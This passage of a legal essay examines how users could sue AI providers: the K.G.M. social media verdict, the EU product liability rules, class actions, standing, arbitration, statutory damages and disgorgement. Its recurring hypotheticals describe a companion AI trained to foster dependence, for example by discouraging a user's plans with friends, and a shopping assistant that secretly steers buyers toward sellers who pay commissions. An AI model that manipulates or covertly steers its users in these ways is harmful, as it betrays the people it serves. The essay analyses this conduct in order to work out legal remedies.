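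The companies first tried to end the case without a trial, partly by arguing that K.G.M. could not prove causation. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025) describes the evidence she relied on. K.G.M. linked the platforms' features to her own harm, testifying that Instagram's infinite scroll harmed her, that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction, and that social media contributed to her anxiety and depression. An expert, Kara Bagot, addressed general causation, concluding that certain features of YouTube could cause such harm. On the claim that the companies should have warned users, K.G.M.'s mother testified that she learned of the dangers from a television programme and would never have given her daughter a phone had she known earlier.

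Google called the causation issues "undeniably complex". Kuhl agreed and said a jury would have to resolve them. Daily Journal's *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits* (2025) reports that, in a separate decision, she let the companies argue to the jurors that others shared the fault.

At trial, K.G.M. said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) quotes her as saying she was on social media "all day long" as a child. According to The Washington Times (2026), she told the court that recommendations, beauty filters and notifications led to anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance). The jurors also heard from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram.

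Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles had other sources. PBS reports that the company often pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. That argument has some force, but a therapist's job is to treat a patient, not to determine what caused the patient's troubles, and K.G.M. did not have to show that social media was the only cause. YouTube focused less on her medical history than on how she used its service, which it said was not social media.

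The judge told the jurors that they could hold a company liable only for harm from the design or operation of its platform, and only if negligence in that design or operation was a substantial factor in the harm. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jury answered yes to the causation question both for negligent design and for failure to warn. It also found against Meta. The think tank AEI, which quotes the judge's instruction, criticises the verdict as a way around the legal protections for online speech.

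Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. The verdict was not unanimous. K.G.M.'s lawyers told MLex that the final vote was 10 to 2. A California civil jury needs only nine of twelve votes, but a federal jury normally has to be unanimous, so the same vote in a federal court would probably have produced no verdict.

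The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta ($2.1 million) and 30% to YouTube ($900,000). It then added $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way. The 70/30 split does not measure how much of K.G.M.'s illness came from social media rather than the rest of her life.

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in June. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. regardless of any content on the platform. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), published by K.G.M.'s lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, also quotes her reference to evidence that YouTube "prioritized its own profits over the safety concerns of its minor users". In a loyalty case, the same evidence would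 help to prove the breach itself.

Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). An appeals court could overturn the verdict without disagreeing with the jury about what made K.G.M. ill, for example by ruling that the law protecting online platforms barred her claims.

A second Los Angeles test case did not show whether another jury would agree, because the defendants settled. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November with two teenagers who blamed its app for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The settlements show that companies will pay to avoid a verdict, but they don't establish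 whether the companies' products caused the harm.

*K.G.M.* shows that a plaintiff can persuade a jury that an engaging design contributed to her depression, even when she had a difficult home life and the science is disputed. But the jurors had to judge one person's story, and nobody asked them for a relative risk, so the case did not solve the one-in-three problem. If juries judged all 300,000 sufferers in the earlier example this way, they might compensate many people whom the design never harmed. The lonely user also has a weaker story than K.G.M., who described a childhood of heavy use. An adult who became ill after a year has a shorter history with the product and more possible causes that predate it.

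### Why a conversation is different from a feed

The lonely user would have evidence that K.G.M. lacked, because a companion's record contains both sides of a conversation. A social media record can show which posts appeared on the screen and how long the user looked at them, but rarely what she thought of them. The companion's record might show the lonely user mentioning a dinner with friends, the companion saying that it would miss her, and the user cancelling the dinner a few minutes later. Such exchanges, repeated over months, would be good evidence that the companion influenced her behaviour.

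The companion generates its own messages, so a court also wouldn't have to separate the effect of the design from the effect of other people's posts, as the jury in *K.G.M.* had to. The lonely user would still have to connect those messages to a disloyal design.

Saved conversations may also show when the user's decline began. If she wrote cheerfully about her friends in January and said in June that she had nobody left to talk to, an expert can compare that change with the hours she spent using the assistant. People often misremember a bad year, so a conversation saved at the time is more reliable than testimony given three years later.

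But the chat log can also help the provider. People confide in AI companions, so the log may describe a divorce, a drinking problem or an earlier breakdown that the user would rather not discuss in court. It may also show that she called the companion the only thing keeping her going, or that the companion urged her to see a doctor or call a friend. OpenAI has argued in *Raine* that ChatGPT told Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help.

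An AI companion's replies depend on what each user says, which makes research on other people harder to apply to a particular plaintiff. Infinite scroll works roughly the same way for everyone, but two users of the same companion may have very different conversations. A study that finds harm on average won't show which kind of conversation caused it. An expert would need to show that the plaintiff's chat log contains the behaviour that the study linked to depression.

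Even a complete log won't show what happened at work or how she would have spent her evenings without the companion. It can help prove that the companion kept her at home, but medical evidence has to connect staying at home with her depression.

### The European Union's new rules on proof

European law is about to make some of this easier to prove. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It is due to apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. A companion on sale before then stays under the old rules unless its provider later modifies it substantially.

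The directive settles several points that American courts are still arguing about. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, whether or not they pay. It excludes information, so a provider might argue that a companion's messages are only information. That argument is weaker against a claim about how the provider trained the companion. Personal injury under the directive includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, and the preamble refers to damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. Diagnosed depression could qualify, but ordinary loneliness probably would not.

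A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the needs of the group the company intends it for, which would help users of a companion marketed to lonely people. A warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. The company also can't use its terms to limit liability, so a $200 cap would not apply to this kind of claim. It could still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict that defence.

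The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive provides help with each step:

- Once she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the provider fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
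- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what she cannot prove is likely.

The provider can rebut any of these presumptions. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity and says a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The presumptions build on earlier case law. Mondaq cites *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), in which the EU's highest court allowed national courts to infer that a vaccine caused an illness even without scientific consensus.

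These rules may not help a user whose chance of being an extra case is one in three, because she would have to show that a causal link is "likely". The presumption for typical damage may suit her better. If courts came to accept depression as a typical result of retention-trained companions, she would not have to prove that hers was one of the extra cases. The provider would then try to rebut the presumption with the same statistics, and the result might depend on how much proof a national court required from the provider. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

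A directive takes effect through national laws, and most countries were running late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that three of the 27 member states had finished by September: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken only early steps, and the other five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. Germany seems to have caught up since then. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, an article on a German technology site, says the new law will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. If a country misses the deadline, a user generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

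Claims will also depend on national law. Finland and Sweden have proposed to drop the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which would make the presumption easier to obtain. Lanphear and colleagues question whether the directive allows that. Each country also decides how far to compensate pain and suffering, which could make up much of the award for a depressive illness.

The directive does not compensate the buyers in the steering case, because it covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any of those harms. Like American product liability law, it deals with unsafe products. The buyers would have to rely on other national or European law.

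In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made causation easier to prove in claims based on a company's fault. Such claims might have covered lost money in countries whose law already allows compensation for it. But the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while centre-right members said Europe needed less regulation.

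## Grouping many small claims

A buyer in the steering case who wants her $25 back would have to pay $30 to file in a California small claims court, or $405 in federal court. She could recover the fee if she won, but few people would spend a day in court over $25. A class action on behalf of all 10 million buyers would make the case worth bringing. Class action lawyers usually take a share of what the class recovers, and nothing if it loses. If the class recovered the full $250 million, a quarter share would be $62.5 million, which would pay for experts and years of work.

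### How a court certifies a class

A class action begins as an ordinary lawsuit whose named plaintiffs say they are suing for everyone in the same position. The result binds those other people only if a judge certifies the class. In federal court, Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets four initial requirements:

- The class has too many members for each to join the suit separately.
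- The members' claims share at least one question of law or fact.
- The named plaintiffs' claims are typical of the rest.
- The named plaintiffs and their lawyers will represent everyone adequately.

The steered buyers could probably meet all four requirements. A class that wants money must usually also show that a class action is better than the alternatives and that common questions predominate over individual ones. When each claim is worth $25, no buyer would sue alone, so the provider would mainly dispute whether common questions predominate.

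The two sides normally argue about certification after exchanging documents, and the judge can examine the evidence closely. The losing side may ask an appeals court to review the decision immediately. If the judge certifies the class, the members receive notice and can opt out, and the outcome binds everyone who stays in. Most certified cases settle, because certification raises the provider's potential loss from the value of a few named plaintiffs' claims to $250 million. The judge must then decide whether the settlement is fair.

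A question is common if the same evidence answers it for every class member. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged sex discrimination, because local managers had decided pay and promotion at their own discretion and the women had no convincing evidence of a single policy behind the decisions. To assess predominance, a judge considers how important the common questions are and how much of the trial they would take up. Differences in the amount each member lost don't usually prevent certification if a formula can calculate the losses. But under *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the formula must measure only the loss caused by the wrong the class is suing over.

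### One ranking rule, many conversations

Suppose the shopping assistant's code adds a fixed bonus to the score of every seller that pays a commission. The same documents would show for all 10 million buyers that the bonus existed, that the provider hid it and that it moved those sellers up the list. If every buyer used the same service on the same terms, a court could also decide for all of them at once whether the provider owed a duty of loyalty. An expert could then calculate each overpayment from the purchase records.

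The buyers would have more trouble with an ordinary fraud claim, because each might have to show that she relied on a false statement. Under many consumer protection acts, the test is what would mislead a reasonable customer, which is the same question for every buyer. In *Garner v. Amazon* (2025), a federal judge in Seattle certified a nationwide class of registered users of Amazon's Alexa assistant under Washington's act. The users say Amazon kept and used their voice recordings without properly telling them. Although every recording was different, all the users were challenging the same practice.

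Differences among state laws can also keep consumers from suing as a single nationwide class. A federal appeals court threw out a nationwide class in *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012) because the buyers' home states had materially different consumer laws. A federal loyalty statute would avoid that problem.

Predominance is harder to show if the provider only tells a language model to favour certain sellers, without a fixed ranking rule, because the effect of that shared instruction varies between buyers. Wu and colleagues found that models recommended sponsored flights more often to users who seemed well off. The model might also mention the sponsorship to only some buyers, or persuade one with false praise and another with accurate facts. The class could estimate an average effect from a sample of purchases. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed such evidence where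 each class member could have relied on the same sample in an individual suit. An average would help most if the overcharge was similar across buyers.

In the dependence case, the users could use common evidence to prove that the provider trained its companion to keep people talking, but not to prove their injuries. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes three suits it filed against OpenAI in October over conversations that had little in common. Mathias Habib, who was 15, wanted to improve himself, Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. The lawyers blame the same kind of design in all three suits, but each jury would have to read a different set of messages and medical records.

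The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), which involved a proposed settlement for people exposed to asbestos. They had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time, and only some were ill. The Court held that common questions did not predominate over individual ones.

Users of an AI companion could ask a judge to certify a class only on the question of whether its design was disloyal, and then prove their injuries separately. Federal courts disagree about when Rule 23 allows this. Paying users could also sue only for their subscription fees, arguing that they paid for a companion that would serve their interests. That claim suits a class action much better, but it would not compensate anyone for depression or help people who used the companion for free.

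### Standing in federal court

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning she suffered a concrete harm that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The requirement comes from the Constitution, so Congress cannot remove it by giving people a right to sue.

The leading recent decision is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Sergio Ramirez, who found out when a car dealer refused to sell to him, brought a class action, and a jury awarded damages to every member of the class. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of them had standing to seek damages over the false flag, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false information in their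 files, but no outsider had seen it. The majority compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a drawer.

Losing money is a concrete harm, so a buyer who overpaid by $25 has standing. The provider would look for class members who lost nothing, such as buyers who would have chosen the same seller anyway. Under *TransUnion*, every class member must have standing to collect damages, but the Supreme Court left open whether a judge may certify a class that includes some unharmed people. The Court agreed to answer that question in *Labcorp v. Davis*, then dismissed the case in 2025 without deciding it.

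Disloyalty that causes no loss is a harder case. Suppose the assistant found a buyer the best price available, but its provider still secretly took $15. Under *TransUnion*, an intangible harm can be concrete if it closely resembles one that courts have traditionally recognised. Trust law may provide such a harm, because a trustee who makes a secret profit must hand it over even if the beneficiary lost nothing.

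A federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning in *Packer v. Raging Capital Management* (2024). A securities statute requires large shareholders to give a company any profit they make from quick trades in its shares. The court held that the company suffers a concrete harm when a shareholder keeps such a profit, because the statute treats the shareholder as a fiduciary.

*Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020) weighs against standing. Retired workers accused their pension plan's managers of investing disloyally and carelessly. Their pensions were fixed and the plan had paid them in full, so the Supreme Court found no standing. It rejected the comparison with a private trust, whose beneficiaries share in the gains and losses. A provider would argue that a buyer who paid the best price, like those retirees, received everything she was owed. She could answer that the provider made its secret profit by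 spending her money. Her argument would be stronger if a statute made the provider a fiduciary and gave her a right to the commission.

State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, as Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his dissent in *TransUnion*. Some states let people sue over a violation of their rights without further harm, but others are stricter. In *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), a California appeals court rejected a job applicant's claim under a federal credit reporting law because he had suffered no concrete injury. California's Unfair Competition Law separately requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

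Defendants can usually move a large class action from state to federal court. But a federal judge who finds that the plaintiffs lack standing must send the case back instead of dismissing it. A provider that argues that nobody was harmed may therefore end up back in state court.

### Arbitration clauses

Many consumer contracts prevent class actions by requiring each customer to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers complained that the company had charged $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it advertised as free. California law treated many bans on class actions as unfair when each claim was small. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrode California's rule. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, doubted that any rational lawyer would take a case worth $30.22.

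Only some of the companies behind the major assistants use such clauses. In their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Microsoft required most American consumers to arbitrate individually, though OpenAI let new users opt out within 30 days. Anthropic's consumer terms for Claude and Google's general terms, which cover Gemini, sent disputes to courts in California and had no arbitration clause. If the steering provider used terms like OpenAI's, a class could include only the buyers who had opted out, unless a court refused to enforce the clause.

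An arbitration clause may also fail to protect a second company. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports on users who accuse Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. The judge refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed the proposed class's antitrust claim.

### Mass arbitration

In consumer arbitration, the company usually pays most of the fees. Lawyers realised they could sign up thousands of customers and file all their demands at once, so the company would owe millions before an arbitrator heard any case. The delivery company DoorDash faced such a filing from 5,010 couriers. It owed $1,900 in fees for each, about $9.5 million in total, and asked to resolve the claims another way. In 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate, as its own contract required.

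Amazon gave up arbitration altogether after users of its Echo speakers, which run Alexa, filed more than 75,000 demands accusing the company of recording them without consent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Amazon faced tens of millions of dollars in fees and had changed its terms to let customers sue in court.

Most companies have kept their arbitration clauses and made mass filings cheaper. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, if 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers filed similar demands within 90 days, the arbitration service would sort the claims into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. Technology Law's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws*, a law firm's guide for companies, likewise recommends arbitration agreements with workable fees for mass filings.

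Batching demands greatly reduces the pressure that fees put on the provider. Suppose 50,000 steered buyers file demands. At DoorDash's rate of $1,900 each, the provider would owe $95 million in fees over losses of $1.25 million. If the demands were grouped into batches of 50, with one fee per batch, it would owe $1.9 million. Even $95 million is less than the provider's $150 million gain, and finding 50,000 clients who each lost $25 would be difficult.

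Courts have set limits on both companies and customers. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a scheme in which the results of a few test cases would bind ticket buyers who had no part in them. The same year, another appeals court refused to make Samsung pay about $4 million in arbitration fees for claims by tens of thousands of customers. A company may therefore insist on arbitration and then delay it by refusing to pay.

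### A fixed sum for each buyer

Lawmakers can make small claims more valuable by setting statutory damages. If a loyalty statute gave each steered buyer $1,000, as the California and Oregon chatbot laws do for violations that injure a user, the provider could owe $10 billion. That is 40 times the $250 million loss and twice the $5 billion that Polinsky and Shavell's formula gives when p is 5%. At that p, the provider would expect to pay $500 million, and steering would be unprofitable whenever p exceeded 1.5%.

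A fixed sum also saves the class from calculating each buyer's loss. Technology Law describes a case that failed at that step. In *Chowning v. Kohl's* (2016), shoppers accused the company of advertising discounts from inflated former prices. A federal court rejected every method they proposed for calculating what Kohl's should pay back, and ruled against them. The steered buyers could calculate their loss by comparing prices if another seller offered the same item, but not if the assistant had recommended a different product of uncertain value.

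The objection to statutory damages is that a sum meant to make one person's claim worthwhile becomes enormous when a court multiplies it by millions of claims. An honest provider might settle a weak case rather than risk a mistaken judgment for $10 billion. Courts occasionally intervene, as in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022). A jury found that the company had made about 1.85 million illegal calls, so at the statutory minimum of $500 each, it owed $925 million. A federal appeals court said so large a total might be unconstitutional and told the trial judge to consider whether it was.

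A legislature can cap the total in advance. The federal Truth in Lending Act limits a lender's statutory damages in a class action to $1 million or 1% of its net worth, whichever is less. In the steering case, that cap would leave statutory damages with almost no deterrent effect. A cap of at least $3 billion would work better, because an award of that size cancels the provider's gain when p is 5%.

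### The Illinois experience

Illinois has tested statutory damages on a large scale. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or her actual damages if they are higher.

For years, few people used the law. Then in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued a theme park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that he did not need to show any harm beyond the violation itself. A user with a similar right could sue over an assistant's disloyalty even if it caused her no other harm.

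Facebook later agreed to pay $650 million to settle claims over software that recognised faces in photographs. TikTok's owner settled for $92 million in a case that also involved other privacy laws, and Google settled for $100 million over its photo service. These cases suited class treatment because each company had collected data from everyone in much the same way. Before Facebook settled, a federal appeals court had upheld the class certification and found that taking a face scan without consent was a concrete harm.

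The strongest argument against the law came from *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023). Latrina Cothron, a manager at the restaurant chain White Castle, had to scan her finger to see her pay records. The Illinois Supreme Court decided that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, far more than they could plausibly have lost. The majority said that trial courts could award less and suggested that the legislature reconsider the law.

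In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that repeated scans of one person by the same company and method count as one violation. Counted at $1,000 to $5,000 per worker, White Castle's exposure falls to between $9.5 million and $47.5 million. The amendment did not change the right to sue or the damages for each violation.

A loyalty statute would need the same precision. If it awarded $1,000 for every steered purchase, someone who shopped through her assistant once a week could claim $52,000 a year. California's companion law uses the phrase "per violation" but doesn't specify whether a notice missing from 100 conversations counts once or 100 times. Counting each user once would keep most of the deterrent effect and avoid the result in *White Castle*.

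### How much of the money reaches buyers

A large settlement can still pay most victims nothing if they don't file claims. *Consumers and Class Actions*, a 2019 report by Federal Trade Commission staff, examined 149 consumer class actions. In settlements that required people to file, the median claims rate was 9%, and the average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%. The rate was much higher in the Facebook settlement, where about 1.6 million people, more than a fifth of the class, filed claims and received nearly $400 each. That was much less than the statutory minimum of $1,000, but more than most consumer settlements pay.

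At a 4% claims rate, only 400,000 of the steered buyers would file, for a total of $10 million. If the settlement let the provider keep the unclaimed money, the provider would keep $140 million of its gain, before legal fees. If the provider instead had to pay $250 million into a fund and could not take any of it back, the low claims rate would not weaken deterrence. A simpler solution in the steering case is to refund each buyer's payment card, since the provider knows who bought what. A judge could refuse to approve a settlement that made buyers fill in forms for no good reason.

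Whether lawyers' share looks modest or excessive depends on the total used to calculate it. In 2015, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported on consumer finance class settlements worth $2.7 billion, of which about 18% went to lawyers' fees and expenses. The judge in the Facebook case awarded $97.5 million in fees, or 15% of the fund.

The lawyers' share can be much higher when few people claim. In *Pearson v. NBTY* (2014), buyers of a dietary supplement received about $865,000 in total, and the trial judge approved about $1.9 million for their lawyers. The appeals court rejected the settlement and said that judges should compare the fee with what the class actually receives. In the steering case, a fee of $62.5 million would be a quarter of a $250 million fund but more than six times the $10 million that buyers might claim.

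### Serious injuries and the OpenAI cases

People with serious injuries usually sue separately, and courts coordinate their cases. Each plaintiff keeps her own claim and right to a trial, but one judge handles the shared evidence and legal disputes. The judge then chooses a few cases for test trials, often called bellwethers. Their verdicts don't bind the other plaintiffs, but they help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

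The main American proceeding of this kind about an AI assistant is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, California's coordination proceeding No. 5431. In November 2025, lawyers for people who blamed ChatGPT for deaths and mental illness asked the courts to coordinate eight suits. In their petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they argue that common issues predominate because the cases involve the same company, product and product version. They allege that ChatGPT's persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and replies affirming users' emotions were among the causes of dependency.

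A dependence class would make much the same argument, but coordination is easier to obtain because no plaintiff gives up control of her claim. OpenAI supported the petition for coordination. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiffs in two of the cases, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition in February 2026 and paused the cases until a coordination judge took over, which delayed rulings on whether the claims were valid.

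Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In August he approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) names Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Coordination covers only California's state courts, so it excludes *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the federal case.

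The suits against social media companies are further along and show how slowly this process can move. The federal proceeding began in 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *MDL Case Mgmt Order No. 10 Pretrial Schedule and Bellwether Selection* (2024) set the first trial for October 2025, but by May 2026 the date had slipped to 15 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). California's separate state proceeding moved faster and produced the *K.G.M.* verdict in March.

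Even test trials are hard to combine. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that a plaintiffs' lawyer asked to try two cases together, and Meta's lawyer replied that they were "fundamentally different". Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute before a later round of trials over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Such evidence could affect the finding on causation for one plaintiff but be irrelevant for another.

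Coordination makes individual suits cheaper. If documents and experts on the companion's design cost $10 million, 33 plaintiffs would pay about $300,000 each, while 2,000 would pay $5,000 each. But every plaintiff needs evidence about her own illness. A user whose depression cost her $30,000 may have a claim that is too individual for a class action and too small for its own trial. Her best chance would be a settlement covering many users, reached after a few plaintiffs with worse injuries have won.

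### Proposed classes over privacy and children's data

OpenAI also faces proposed class actions, but these are about data. In one, two ChatGPT users say the company misled them about privacy because people at outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The other, *Doe v. OpenAI*, was filed by a mother and her two children in a California federal court on 13 October 2026 and concerns the company's acquisition of children's data (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

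These complaints are better suited to class actions than the lawsuits over deaths and mental illness, because a company can apply one data practice to millions of people. A judge could decide whether OpenAI's privacy statements were misleading without studying each conversation. The children's case could depend on how the company obtained the data and whether it had valid consent. Both groups would still have to show standing. They could compare the alleged practices to invasions of privacy, which count as a harm under *TransUnion*, but a user whose chats no reviewer opened might have trouble proving that harm.

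Both suits could succeed without a general duty of loyalty, though their claims resemble the limit on data use in the HAI brief. If a judge certifies either class, the buyers in the steering case could cite the decision to argue that personalised conversations don't prevent a class action over a single hidden practice.

### Representative actions in Europe

The European Union has organisations, rather than individual victims, sue on behalf of a group. Under its Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, approved consumer groups and public bodies can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice and to order compensation or refunds. The directive covers breaches of many EU laws, including those on data protection, unfair commercial practices and defective products.

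The steering case might qualify because EU law bans undisclosed paid rankings in search results, although a provider could argue that a single recommendation is not a search result. Consumers' contracts rarely prevent group claims, since EU law generally treats forced-arbitration clauses as unfair.

Each country decides whether consumers must opt in to the action or are included unless they opt out. Consumers who live in another country must always opt in. Germany requires everyone to register, while the Netherlands generally includes Dutch residents automatically. If only 4% of steered buyers registered for a German action, the provider would owe at most $10 million, because the action would not cover the other buyers.

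European consumer groups also have less funding than American class lawyers. The losing side normally pays the winner's costs, and the directive discourages punitive damages. Outside investors can fund a case where national law allows it, but the court must be able to check that the investors do not control the case or have a conflict of interest. A consumer group with a small budget may therefore ask only for an order to stop the steering, which it can obtain without proving that any buyer lost money.

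## What courts can order, and whether it changes company conduct

A user who wins her case can ask for compensation, the provider's profit, punitive damages, or an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. These remedies require different proof and give the provider different incentives. The table applies them to the steering case, where the provider gains $150 million and the buyers lose $250 million. The last column shows the enforcement probability at which steering stops being profitable.

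| Remedy | What the buyers must prove besides the breach | Total award | Steering stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | That the breach caused a loss, and how much | $250 million | p = 60% |
| Disgorgement | The provider's profit and its link to the breach | $150 million | p = 100% |
| Compensation plus nine times as much in punitive damages | The loss, and usually fraud or malice | $2.5 billion | p = 6% |
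| Injunction | That the steering is likely to continue | None | No threshold, since the provider keeps its past commissions |

### Giving up the profit

Under an old and strict rule of fiduciary law, people who profit from their position without fully informed consent can be made to hand over the profit (disgorgement), even if they acted honestly. In *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), Tom Boardman was the solicitor of a family trust that owned 27% of a textile company. He thought the company was badly run, and the trustees did not want to buy more of it. He and one of the trust's beneficiaries therefore bought a controlling stake with their own money and turned the company around. They acted honestly, and the trust's shares also became more valuable. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still ordered them to hand over their profit, less generous payment for their work, because they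 had found the opportunity while acting for the trust and had not obtained fully informed consent.

The rule that disloyal fiduciaries must give up their profits is meant to deter disloyalty. In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered three men who had diverted a business opportunity from the firms they worked for. They argued that a fiduciary should keep any profit he could have made without a breach. The court refused to change the law, because the certainty of losing the profit discourages disloyalty. According to Blackstone Chambers (2025), the men had earned about $170 million and owed all but 25% of it, which was allowed for their work.

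American courts apply a similar rule. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had published a book about the agency without submitting it for the review he had promised. The government conceded that the book contained no classified information, and nobody could quantify the harm. The US Supreme Court still made him give up his earnings from the book. It called nominal damages a "hollow alternative" and punitive damages "speculative and unusual", but disgorgement "swift and sure".

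Disgorgement was certain in that case because Snepp had published the book under his own name. A provider that hides its commissions would owe the full $150 million only if someone found out and sued, although no buyer would have to prove that a cheaper offer existed. At p = 5%, the expected cost is $7.5 million. Even if the easier proof made every suit succeed, discovery and suits would be no more likely, so p would rise only to 10% and the expected cost to $15 million.

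Disgorgement is also a weak deterrent by design. A provider certain to be caught would break even, so if the chance of being caught is any lower, it can expect to profit from steering. A court can't solve this by demanding several times the profit, because disgorgement traditionally reaches only the net profits that the wrongdoing caused and cannot serve as a penalty. The US Supreme Court described these limits in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), which also confirmed that a court can order disgorgement even if the victim of a securities fraud lost no money. An allowance like the one in *Rukhadze* would reduce the provider's bill further, to $112.5 million.

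Disgorgement would give one buyer $15, less than the $25 she lost. She normally has to choose between that and damages, so disgorgement is useful mainly when she can't prove her loss. Whether she can get it also depends on the claim she brings. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs cannot use the state's Unfair Competition Law to take profits that were never theirs. The provider would argue that its commissions came from the sellers. A claim for breach of fiduciary duty avoids that argument, because the law treats a fiduciary's secret commission as belonging to the person the fiduciary serves.

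### Which profit came from the dependence

In the dependence case, the provider has no commission to hand over. It earns subscription fees that its users agreed to pay, and only part of that money comes from training the companion to keep them talking. A court would need a way to separate that part from the rest. In a Kentucky case cited in *Sripetch*, a man had opened a cave to tourists, and about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The court gave the neighbour a third of the profits, even though he could not reach the cave from his own property. A companion's revenue has no similar boundary to show how much of it came from the training.

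Suppose the companion brings in $200 million a year and a loyal version would have brought in $150 million. The profit from disloyalty is $50 million a year, less any extra costs. Nobody sold the loyal version, so the two sides would hire experts to estimate its revenue. The provider's own experiments would be the best evidence, if it had kept a group of users on an older version for long enough.

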